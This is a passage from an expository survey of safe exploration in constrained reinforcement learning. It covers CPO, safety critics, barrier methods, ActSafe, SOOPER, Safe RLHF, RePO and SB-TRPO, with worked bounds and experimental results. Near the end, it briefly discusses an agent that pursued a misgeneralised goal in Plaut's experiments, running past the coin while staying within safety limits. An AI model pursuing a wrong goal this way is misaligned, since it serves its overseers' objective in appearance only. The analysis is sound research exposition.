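For long tasks, though, the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the excess can be up to 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted danger of an episode cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. To keep the excess at 1 when ε is 0.1, D would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. (The requirement is milder in practice, since ε also shrinks as the policies get closer.)

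Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit if the first policy is safe. It adds a penalty to the estimated danger for divergence between the old and new policies, but when γ is near 1 the penalty is so large that the policy would hardly change. They replace the penalty with the trust region to allow larger steps, accepting that the policy may sometimes exceed the limit.

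The algorithm used in practice is a further approximation. It treats reward and danger as linear functions of the parameters near the current policy and the KL divergence as a quadratic one, as *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains. The advantages are also estimated from a limited number of episodes, whereas the guarantee relies on exact gradients, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*. Sometimes no nearby policy satisfies the approximate constraint. In that case, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) improves the reward and projects the policy back to the constraint.

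In the original experiments, CPO trained networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots while enforcing the constraints. Two years later, OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a harder set of simulated robot tasks for measuring safety during training. Its 18 benchmark environments change layout at random in every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used these environments to compare CPO with two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, each run with and without a Lagrange multiplier on danger. They judged each method by the reward and danger of its final policy and by its average danger per step over the whole of training. To their surprise, CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods, which have no comparable guarantee for each update. The approximations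 in CPO are a likely reason, and the result shows that a bound for the exact update is weak evidence about how a program that approximates it will behave.

### A critic that overestimates danger

CPO needs a measured cost at every step. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume only a signal that indicates when a catastrophic failure has occurred. They do not assume a known safe policy, and they acknowledge that their agent therefore has to fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid.

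The agent trains a second neural network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability of failure after each action. The training rule raises the estimate for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. These effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, but an unfamiliar action keeps its raised estimate and looks dangerous until the agent has data on it.

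Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and uses the critic to estimate the action's danger. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) times χ minus the recent failure rate, or (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate), where χ is the limit on the failure probability. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, an action passes if its estimate is at most 0.0002. When the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative, and the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate among those it draws.

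The theoretical guarantee extends the one for CPO. With high probability, the failure probability after an update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. A large enough overestimate cancels the error terms. For γ = 0.99, D = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the last term is 1.4, and an overestimate of 0.014 offsets it. The difficulty is that nobody can measure Δ without knowing the true danger, and early in training the critic may well be too low.

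Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if χ shrinks like 1/√t, the total number of failures in T steps is of order √(SAT). This bound grows with the number of states, S, so it gives no guarantee for robots with continuous states.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task, and without leaving a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, which was so hard that every method started from a controller that could already stand. The methods compared included CPO, learning without a constraint, a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and a critic that used the disagreement among several networks instead of deliberate overestimation.

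With χ = 0.03, the conservative critic cut failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. But quite a few failures occurred even with χ = 0. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors early in training. The theorem cannot account for these errors precisely.

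### A barrier that rises before the limit

An agent that starts with a known safe policy can try never to cross the limit at all. With one constraint, a log-barrier method maximises

V_r(π) + η log(τ − V_c(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The difference τ − V_c(π) is the margin of the policy, and its logarithm falls without bound as the margin goes to zero.

In the shortcut example, the best permitted policy takes the shortcut 20 percent of the time and earns 6.8. With η = 0.1, the barrier method settles on taking it 17.5 percent of the time and earns 6.7. With η = 0.01, it settles on 19.75 percent and earns 6.79. Near any given policy, the barrier acts like a penalty of η/margin on each unit of danger. At 17.5 percent the margin is 0.00125, so the penalty is 0.1/0.00125 = 80, which is the Lagrange multiplier from before. The barrier method raises the penalty while the policy is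 still within the limit, whereas a primal-dual learner reaches the same penalty by breaking the limit and raising the penalty afterwards.

A large update could still jump over the barrier. To prevent this, Ni and Kamgarpour use an algorithm called LB-SGD and compute the step size from a low estimate of the margin and a high estimate of how fast it can shrink. Each step can then use up only part of the margin. Their proof makes three assumptions about safety.

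- The agent starts with a known policy that has some margin under every constraint.
- Action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and the algorithm knows constants that bound the change.
- Near the limits, there is always a direction in which all the constraints that are close to breaking get safer at some minimum rate ℓ.

The last condition would fail if, for example, a robot close to its limits on both collisions and battery use could reduce one only by increasing the other. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this condition, the margin may shrink to the order of e^(−1/η). For η = 0.01 that is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small to measure with any realistic amount of data. When the condition holds, every updated policy keeps a margin of at least cη with high probability, where the constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints.

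The final policy is near-optimal if the policy class is also rich enough and the policies keep exploring. Softmax policies, a common choice for discrete actions, keep exploring only if something prevents them from becoming deterministic. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For a comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average, the number grows like 1/ε⁴.

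Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6-by-6 grid with two hazardous zones and a separate limit for each. They compared it with a barrier method that has a fixed step size and with a primal-dual method that aims below the limit. All three stayed safe, but the other two needed hand-tuned step sizes, and tuning in a real environment could itself break the limit. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was within about 0.02 of the limit, while the primal-dual method was still 0.5 away. The barrier method with a well-chosen fixed step size learned fastest.

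This grid test did not include neural networks or continuous states, and it used far fewer runs than the theorem requires. With η = 0.01 and ℓ = 1, the theorem's formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs per update, leaving out constants, while the experiment used 3,000. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors may occasionally produce a policy that exceeds the limit. When this happened in their experiments, they returned to an earlier policy, took more samples and made the steps smaller.

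### Safe exploratory policies in learning from human feedback

A learner may also run policies that never appear in its sequence of updates. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people judge the model's responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted the barrier method to this setting. The reward is helpfulness, and each constraint requires an average harmlessness score to stay above a threshold. The margin is the difference between the two. (The average is over prompts as well as responses, which the next section takes up.)

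The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, uses evaluators' judgments instead of numerical scores. Evaluators say which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, or whether a single response is acceptable. A standard model of such choices converts the share of votes into a difference in score. For example, if 73 percent of evaluators prefer one response, its score is about 1 higher than the other's, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

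The algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly in many random directions and has evaluators compare the responses before and after to find out which changes would help. Each shifted model is itself a policy whose responses people read, so Chen and colleagues require it to meet the constraints too.

Each update goes as follows.

1. The current model writes responses, and evaluators judge whether each is acceptable. From their answers the algorithm computes a cautious lower estimate of every margin.
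2. For each of many random directions, a shifted model answers the same prompt. Both models use the same random numbers, so their responses are identical up to the first word piece on which they differ. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.
3. The algorithm combines the comparisons into an estimate of the barrier's slope.
4. It takes a step short enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

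Chen and colleagues make the same assumptions as Ni and Kamgarpour, and also assume a smooth relation between scores and votes and control over the model's random numbers. They prove that, with high probability, every updated policy keeps a margin of at least cη and every shifted policy keeps at least cη/2. The second bound follows from the first because a shift of size cη/(2L) changes a margin by at most cη/2, where L is the fastest rate at which a margin can change with the parameters.

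The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the number of parameters, d, which is in the billions for a full language model. It is of order 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, so doubling d can multiply it by up to 32.

The first test used an artificial CMDP with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints. The second used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and allowed only 8 newly added numbers to change. Both tests used a primal-dual method for comparison.

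| Test | Method | Updated policies that broke a constraint | Lowest margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, little noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 below the optimum |
| | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below |
| Artificial task, more noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 below |
| | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
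| | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |

In the artificial task, staying safe kept ZO-LBPG's reward 11 to 18 percent below the optimum of 5.31. None of its shifted policies broke a constraint in that task. The language model's helpfulness started at 2.39. Part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from policies that broke the limit, and the policies that stayed within it had an average helpfulness of 2.86.

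The language model's lowest margin, 0.025, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.05. But the margin typically settled near 0.17, and noise alone would push the lowest of some 900 estimates about that far down. The evidence on the shifted language models is weaker. Each wrote only one response per update, so Chen and colleagues could check the average margin but not each individual margin.

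In both tests, the settings came from measurements instead of the theorem. The step size depends on a constant that bounds how sharply the margins can curve, and a smaller constant permits longer steps. For the artificial task, the theoretical formula gives about 89, but the experiment used 0.5, five times the largest curvature measured along the runs. A learner in a new environment would not have those measurements beforehand. Chen and colleagues also computed the margins of error from the spread of the data. The theorem would require the shifts to become arbitrarily small near the limit, but the experiments did not allow this.

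The evaluators were simulated as well. Two other language models supplied the true scores, and each query got 256 random votes based on those scores. By my count, one run of 300 updates used about 157 million votes, far more than any panel of people could supply.

### What a learned model has to get right

Model-based methods can predict the danger of a policy before the agent runs it. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. σ is small near earlier data and takes the place of 1/√n.

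The safety proof depends on calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie within βσ of the prediction for every state, action, and episode, where β is a known multiplier. Gaussian processes meet this requirement if the function belongs to a certain class of smooth functions, with complexity below a known bound. The proof also requires known Lipschitz constants for the environment and the cost, Gaussian noise, and at least one policy known to be safe at the start.

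Like the reward-free method SWEET, ActSafe first ignores the reward. In each episode, it considers only policies that would be safe even under the worst plausible model, and runs the one whose predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it maximises reward over the set of safe policies, which the new data have enlarged.

As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach by enlarging its safe set step by step. If the only way to a better policy leads through unsafe ones, the agent will not find it. The bound on the length of the first stage grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The exact algorithm is also hard to run with continuous states, because it would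 have to keep track of every safe policy and every plausible model.

As and colleagues tested a simplified version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes, while a version that relied on the model's best estimate and an exploration method without safety constraints both did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

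For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They found it impractical to keep an agent safe when its networks start with random weights, so the agent spent its first 200,000 steps collecting data with no penalty for danger. In Safety Gym tasks it then broke the limit much less than CPO and two other methods, though one of those, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. This warm-up was less than 5 percent of all the data, but it replaces the known safe policy that the theorem requires, so an operator would have to run it somewhere that accidents do no harm.

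### A fallback policy from simulation

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start SOOPER from a cautious policy instead of a dangerous warm-up. They obtain this policy from a simulator or recorded data, and the agent falls back on it whenever its new policy might use up too much of the limit.

Before each step, the agent adds the danger it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further danger if it took the proposed action and then used the fallback. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback. For example, if the limit is 1 and the agent has already incurred 0.4, it may take an action with an estimate of 0.5 but not one with an estimate of 0.7. This lets the agent explore places that the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback can still get it out safely.

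The agent practises in its learned model, where unsafe attempts cause no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives as reward a low estimate of what the fallback would collect from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely collect more reward without it. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore. The practice problem has no explicit constraint, so standard deep learning methods can solve it.

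Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER meets the limit in every episode. They also prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, N, if the dynamics are sufficiently smooth. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward, so the agent may collect very little reward while it explores. SOOPER's proof needs assumptions similar to ActSafe's, including calibration and known Lipschitz constants. It also needs a fallback that is safe under every model considered plausible at the start. If the fallback comes from a simulator, this requires knowing how far the simulator can be from reality.

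The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to the model's uncertainty times

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ₀,

where n numbers describe the state, σ₀ is the size of the noise, and C is at least the largest cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, this multiplier is about 5,900. To keep the total penalty below 1, the model's uncertainty would have to be under about 0.0000017. Even for a single fixed quantity, averaging away the noise to that precision would take about 3.5 billion observations.

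The implemented version, like ActSafe's, estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among neural networks, and it also learns the rewards and costs. Wendl and colleagues found these uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but there is no proof that they are calibrated. If every network was trained on data from a dry yard, they may all predict the same braking distance for the robot in rain and be wrong.

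The simulated tests compared SOOPER with three other methods on five tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those the fallback was trained on. The other methods were SAILR, which also intervenes with a backup policy, and two constrained learners without a guarantee during training, CRPO and a primal-dual method. All started from the same cautious policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit in every task, and it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. It also met the limit in a task with camera images and in one where the fallback was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

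Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller made 60 decisions a second, with delays in both the steering and the position measurements. The fallback came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs, the average reward roughly doubled and the average measured danger stayed within the limit throughout.

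This is direct evidence that a neural network agent can improve its performance on a physical machine without exceeding a limit on average danger. It comes from one task with a simulator good enough to produce a safe fallback, and the car returned to a starting position after each attempt. The theorem does not cover the run because it assumes calibrated networks and known smoothness constants, and neither had been established for the real car.

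## When is a limit on average danger not enough?

A policy can meet its limit on expected danger and still concentrate the danger on a few people. Suppose the delivery robot serves 100 customers equally often, and its average collision probability per delivery must not exceed 0.01. It could run a risk of 0.01 on every delivery, or it could be safe for 99 customers and collide every time it visits the other one. Both policies have an expected danger of 0.01, so an algorithm that checks only this number treats them as equally safe.

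### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

The same can happen across the prompts given to a language model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and labelled each answer safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The cost is positive for answers the cost model rates harmful and negative for those it rates harmless.

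Dai and colleagues first wrote down the requirement that every answer to every prompt have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit during training. They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers labelled 2.45 percent of its answers harmful, down from 53.08 percent, and evaluators also found its answers more helpful.

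Under a limit on the average, a negative cost can offset a positive one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe.

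A cost that is never negative prevents this exchange. If every unsafe answer had a cost of 1 and every safe one a cost of 0, the expected danger in the example would be 0.5, however cautious the first answer was. Harmless prompts could still lower the average, though. If one prompt in 100 is about drug overdoses and the limit on harmful answers is 1 percent, the model could answer every overdose prompt harmfully and still meet the limit. Adding harmless prompts to the training data loosens the limit for the dangerous ones further. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for ZO-LBPG also allows this, because it concerns average harmlessness over all prompts.

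Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, which gives the two answers in the example an average cost of 2.5. RePO sorts each training batch into safe and unsafe answers. It makes the safe answers more helpful, and for the unsafe ones it weighs helpfulness against λ times the cost. After each batch, the weight λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a ceiling, and it never falls. After the two answers in the example, RePO would raise λ, whereas Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier.

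The experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The same cost model supplied the training signal and evaluated the results. GPT-4 provided a second evaluation on a partly different set of prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe answers, cost model | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
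| | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost far below 0, yet the same cost model rated almost a quarter of its answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. RePO does not meet the strict requirement either, since GPT-4 still rated about three in ten of its answers unsafe. GPT-4's ratings deserve more weight because RePO did not train against them.

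In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of cost. Their method, RAD, ranks the costs of a model's answers from lowest to highest and compares them, rank by rank, with those of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. The operator can give some ranks more weight than others. With all the weight on the highest-cost answers, 97 percent of a small model's answers were safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, even though the RAD model had the higher average cost. With equal weights, 92 percent were safe.

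But RAD's training constraint is weaker than dominance. It requires the improvements to add up to a chosen amount and does not count the ranks where the new model is worse, so it does not by itself rule out compensation. Chittepu and colleagues report that those ranks typically almost disappear as training converges. Even dominance would not determine who receives the harmful answers, because swapping the costs of two prompts does not change the distribution.

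Other methods still limit the average but are designed to enforce that limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint with high probability. This addresses errors in estimating the average, but even a correct average can hide harm.

An operator can also limit the average danger separately for each category of harm or group of users. Each group then needs its own slack and data. With 100 answers per group, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.136, which is far too wide to check a limit of 1 percent.

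### A limit of zero leaves no slack

Some events are unacceptable even once, whoever bears the danger. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable" in safety-critical work. In their view, choosing a positive limit means confusing the requirement with a setting of the algorithm. The obvious remedy is to set τ to 0, and RePO's strict requirement already amounts to that.

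But a limit of zero removes the slack. Since danger costs are never negative, V_c(π) ≥ 0 for every policy, and no policy can be strictly below the limit. A known safe policy must have c0 = 0, so

τ − c0 = 0 − 0 = 0.

The zero-violation theorems that require slack no longer apply. The mixing rule caps the share of episodes that can use an unknown policy at 0/1 = 0. OptPess-LP runs the known safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's danger falls below (τ + c0)/2, which is now 0. The margins of error shrink with more data but never vanish, so the estimate stays positive and the robot takes the footpath forever, which is perfectly safe but teaches it nothing useful about the yard.

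Data alone cannot establish that a danger is zero. If n trips through a yard end without a collision, the collision probability could still be about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, because

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

After 10,000 uneventful trips, the upper limit on the probability of a collision is 0.0003. To conclude that a collision is impossible, the robot needs more than a record of safe trips. It needs to know, for example, that a fence separates its path from the forklifts.

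Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, works towards zero danger but does not guarantee it from the start. It modifies CPO, which takes short steps within a trust region around the current policy. When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO reduces danger as fast as it can and ignores reward. Suppose the yard has a marked crossing that is never dangerous, but the robot sometimes strays from it into the forklift lane. The best safe policy is to enter the yard and always use the crossing, but keeping out may reduce danger faster. Wagner and colleagues give an example with this structure in which CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter, so it never reaches the best safe policy.

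SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest possible reduction in danger. If the current danger is 0.20 and the safest policy in the trust region has 0.12, then β = 0.75 requires the next policy to have a danger of at most

0.20 − 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.14.

Among the policies that satisfy this, the method chooses the one with the highest reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many states and actions and β is below 1, an exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible danger and the best reward at that level of danger. The danger therefore goes to zero if a policy with zero danger exists.

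The exact version of SB-TRPO requires the danger of every nearby policy, which a learner does not know. The practical version estimates from data which changes reduce danger, and its theorem guarantees only that a small enough step in the right direction reduces danger if those estimates are exact. Neither theorem limits the number of accidents during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled environment, and they explicitly leave out safe exploration. SB-TRPO therefore does not provide the guarantee for the policies the agent runs while learning.

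Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from *Safety Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, all with a limit of zero. After 20 million steps of training, SB-TRPO completed 98 to 100 percent of episodes without a violation in three tasks, but only 66 to 79 percent in the four harder ones. CPO was safer in three of those four, with 82 to 93 percent, but its average reward was negative in all four. In SB-TRPO's worst task, about one episode in three still contained a violation. They therefore recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

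They also tested the other methods with a limit of 15. In the easier tasks, these methods used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. In the harder tasks, the methods earned somewhat more reward but were clearly less safe. A positive limit can therefore add very little reward, although this comparison covers trained policies, not how much slack a learner needs to explore safely.

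### Limits on every step and on actual outcomes

There can be slack again if danger is measured on a graded scale. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives each move a safety value that must never exceed a limit. For the robot, this value could increase as it gets closer to a forklift. If the limit is 0.5 and the highest value on a known route is 0.3, the robot has 0.2 to spare.

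The agent must also avoid moves that are safe in themselves but lead into a trap, such as an aisle that is clear at the entrance but ends in a forklift lane. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step of the episode. It permits an action only if a cautious estimate of the safety value is within the limit for every possible next state and the agent can continue safely from each of those states. It also adds bonuses for exploring uncertain parts of a route, because the best action may remain forbidden until the agent learns that the steps after it are safe.

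With high probability, the agent then meets the limit at every step of every episode. The theorem covers unsafe states as well as unsafe actions, but it requires much more structure than a limit on average danger does.

- The agent must know which next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. If its list omits a dangerous state, it may enter that state. If the list includes an impossible one, it may reject the best action forever.
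- It starts with a set of safe routes whose safety values it knows.
- Transition probabilities and safety values are linear in known features.
- Whatever lies between a known safe action and another action must also be available, as with intermediate doses of a drug.
- Similar actions must bring similar rewards and lead to similar situations later on.

The regret bound over K episodes is of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, where d is the number of features and Δ is the slack minus an allowance for how much the safety value can vary between the possible next states of an action. In the example, an allowance of 0.15 reduces Δ from 0.2 to 0.05, which makes the bound four times as large. An allowance of 0.2 reduces Δ to zero, and the bound no longer limits the regret. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm can have a regret of at least H/(24Δ²), so the dependence on Δ is not specific to their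 method.

Their limit applies to the underlying safety value of a move, and random noise affects only the agent's measurement of it. In medicine, the harm itself may vary randomly from patient to patient. Suppose a full dose of a drug has an average toxicity of 1. A limit of 0.5 on expected toxicity then permits half a dose. If toxicity varies symmetrically around its average, about half the patients given that dose will experience toxicity above 0.5.

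Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead require each patient's actual toxicity to stay within the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose α meets this requirement if

g(α) × [c(X) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))] ≤ τ,

where c(X) is the average toxicity of a full dose for a patient with features X, κ bounds the size of the random variation, and g(α) is the effect of the dose relative to a full one. With c(X) = 1, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the bracket is about 2.86. The effect may then be at most 0.5/2.86, or 17 percent of a full dose instead of 50. The learner does not know c(X), so it uses a pessimistic estimate of toxicity and an optimistic one of the benefit.

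The regret is of order d√T after T patients. Regret measures the loss relative to the best doses under the same strict limit, so it excludes the benefit lost by giving 17 percent instead of 50.

Dragazis and Pacchiano note that their learner does not need to be given a safe action, because a dose of zero has no toxicity and the limit is positive. The learner does need to know the effect curve g in advance. In this model, a hundredth of a dose teaches the learner as much as a full one, because the random variation shrinks in proportion to the effect. Dividing the observed toxicity by g(α) therefore gives the toxicity of a full dose plus as much noise as a full dose would produce. A small dose would probably teach less if the measuring instrument added errors of its own.

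In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 percent for one that limits only the expected cost. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the second algorithm was not designed to control actual outcomes, but it shows how often a policy can exceed a limit that it meets on average. Another test used battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. It treated a linear model fitted to the data as the truth, so it could not show whether real batteries behave as the theory assumes.

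### Is a constraint only a way of stating the objective?

A more basic objection is that constraints have little to do with exploration. In *Exploring safe exploration*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, evhub distinguishes two reasons for an agent to explore. It may explore within an episode to do better in that same episode, or across episodes, trying something that lowers its reward now so that later policies can be better. Evhub sees work on safe exploration as making the second kind less harmful. A constraint mainly defines which policies are good, as a reward does, so it is part of specifying the objective.

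This describes SB-TRPO and Safe RLHF fairly well, since both use the constraint to shape the final policy and may break it during training, but it does not describe algorithms with zero violation. OptPess-LP and the optimistic planner of Efroni and colleagues can solve the same CMDP with the same limit and the same best policy. The optimistic planner may exceed the limit for many episodes while it learns, whereas OptPess-LP stays within it from the start. Since the objective is identical, the difference must come from how each algorithm chooses the policies it runs while learning. In the same discussion, evhub grants that a constraint contributes to safe exploration to the extent that it restricts exploration across episodes.

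Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies there that existing research aims to prevent accidental mistakes, for example by training a self-driving car without a single collision. Engineers can do this by guiding the training with their own knowledge. The known safe policy in the zero-violation theorems is an example of such knowledge.

Another participant suggests that low regret might be enough. If catastrophes lose enough reward to dominate the total regret, an algorithm with low regret has to avoid them. But this requires a reward that reflects the full harm of a catastrophe, so the designer again has to choose a penalty. A regret of √K after K episodes also allows early accidents. After a million episodes it is 1,000, which allows one accident that adds 1,000 to the regret.

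Part of evhub's concern remains. Exploration may improve an agent's ability to pursue its current goal without revealing that the goal is wrong. The agent that ran past the coin in Plaut's experiments could have done so while staying within any limit on collisions.

### When an average is the right thing to limit

Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, points out in the same discussion that not all unwanted behaviour is an accident. A robot arm crashing into a table is an accident, but engineers also want the arm to avoid movements that cause unnecessary wear. A limit on average wear makes sense, and Wagner and colleagues likewise accept positive limits for wear and resource use. Heating is another example. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a controller that minimises energy use and treats thermal comfort as a constraint. A room that is slightly too cold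 for an hour does no lasting damage, and the controller can correct the temperature afterwards.

A limit on the average works best for harms that are frequent, bounded and recoverable, and that people are willing to add up. Suppose each delivery causes between 0 and 1 euro of wear, and the expected wear per delivery is limited to 0.20 euros. Over 10,000 deliveries, the expected total is at most 2,000 euros. If deliveries are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 5 percent chance that the total exceeds about 2,122 euros, so the operator can budget for the wear.

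A rare accident can have the same expected cost and still be impossible to budget for this way. If the accident costs 200,000 euros and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each delivery, then over 10,000 deliveries the operator has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying at least 200,000 euros.

Whether harms can be added up also depends on who suffers them. A comfortable hour in a flat may make up for a cold hour in the same flat, but it doesn't help the tenant next door. Setting a separate limit for each flat prevents the controller from offsetting one tenant's discomfort with another's comfort, while still letting it average over time within each flat.

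Where these conditions hold, a limit on expected danger is more practical than the stricter alternatives because the planner can use linear programming and a positive limit can leave the learner room to try things. Researchers still use such limits for language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the expected-cost problem of Safe RLHF but trades off reward against cost when the model generates text, without changing its weights.

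An operator can also handle each danger differently. The delivery robot could have an average limit on wear, a separate limit on damaged parcels for each customer, and a fence that keeps it away from people. The learner then needs slack in the limits on wear and damaged parcels, but the fence works even if the learner has misjudged the danger.
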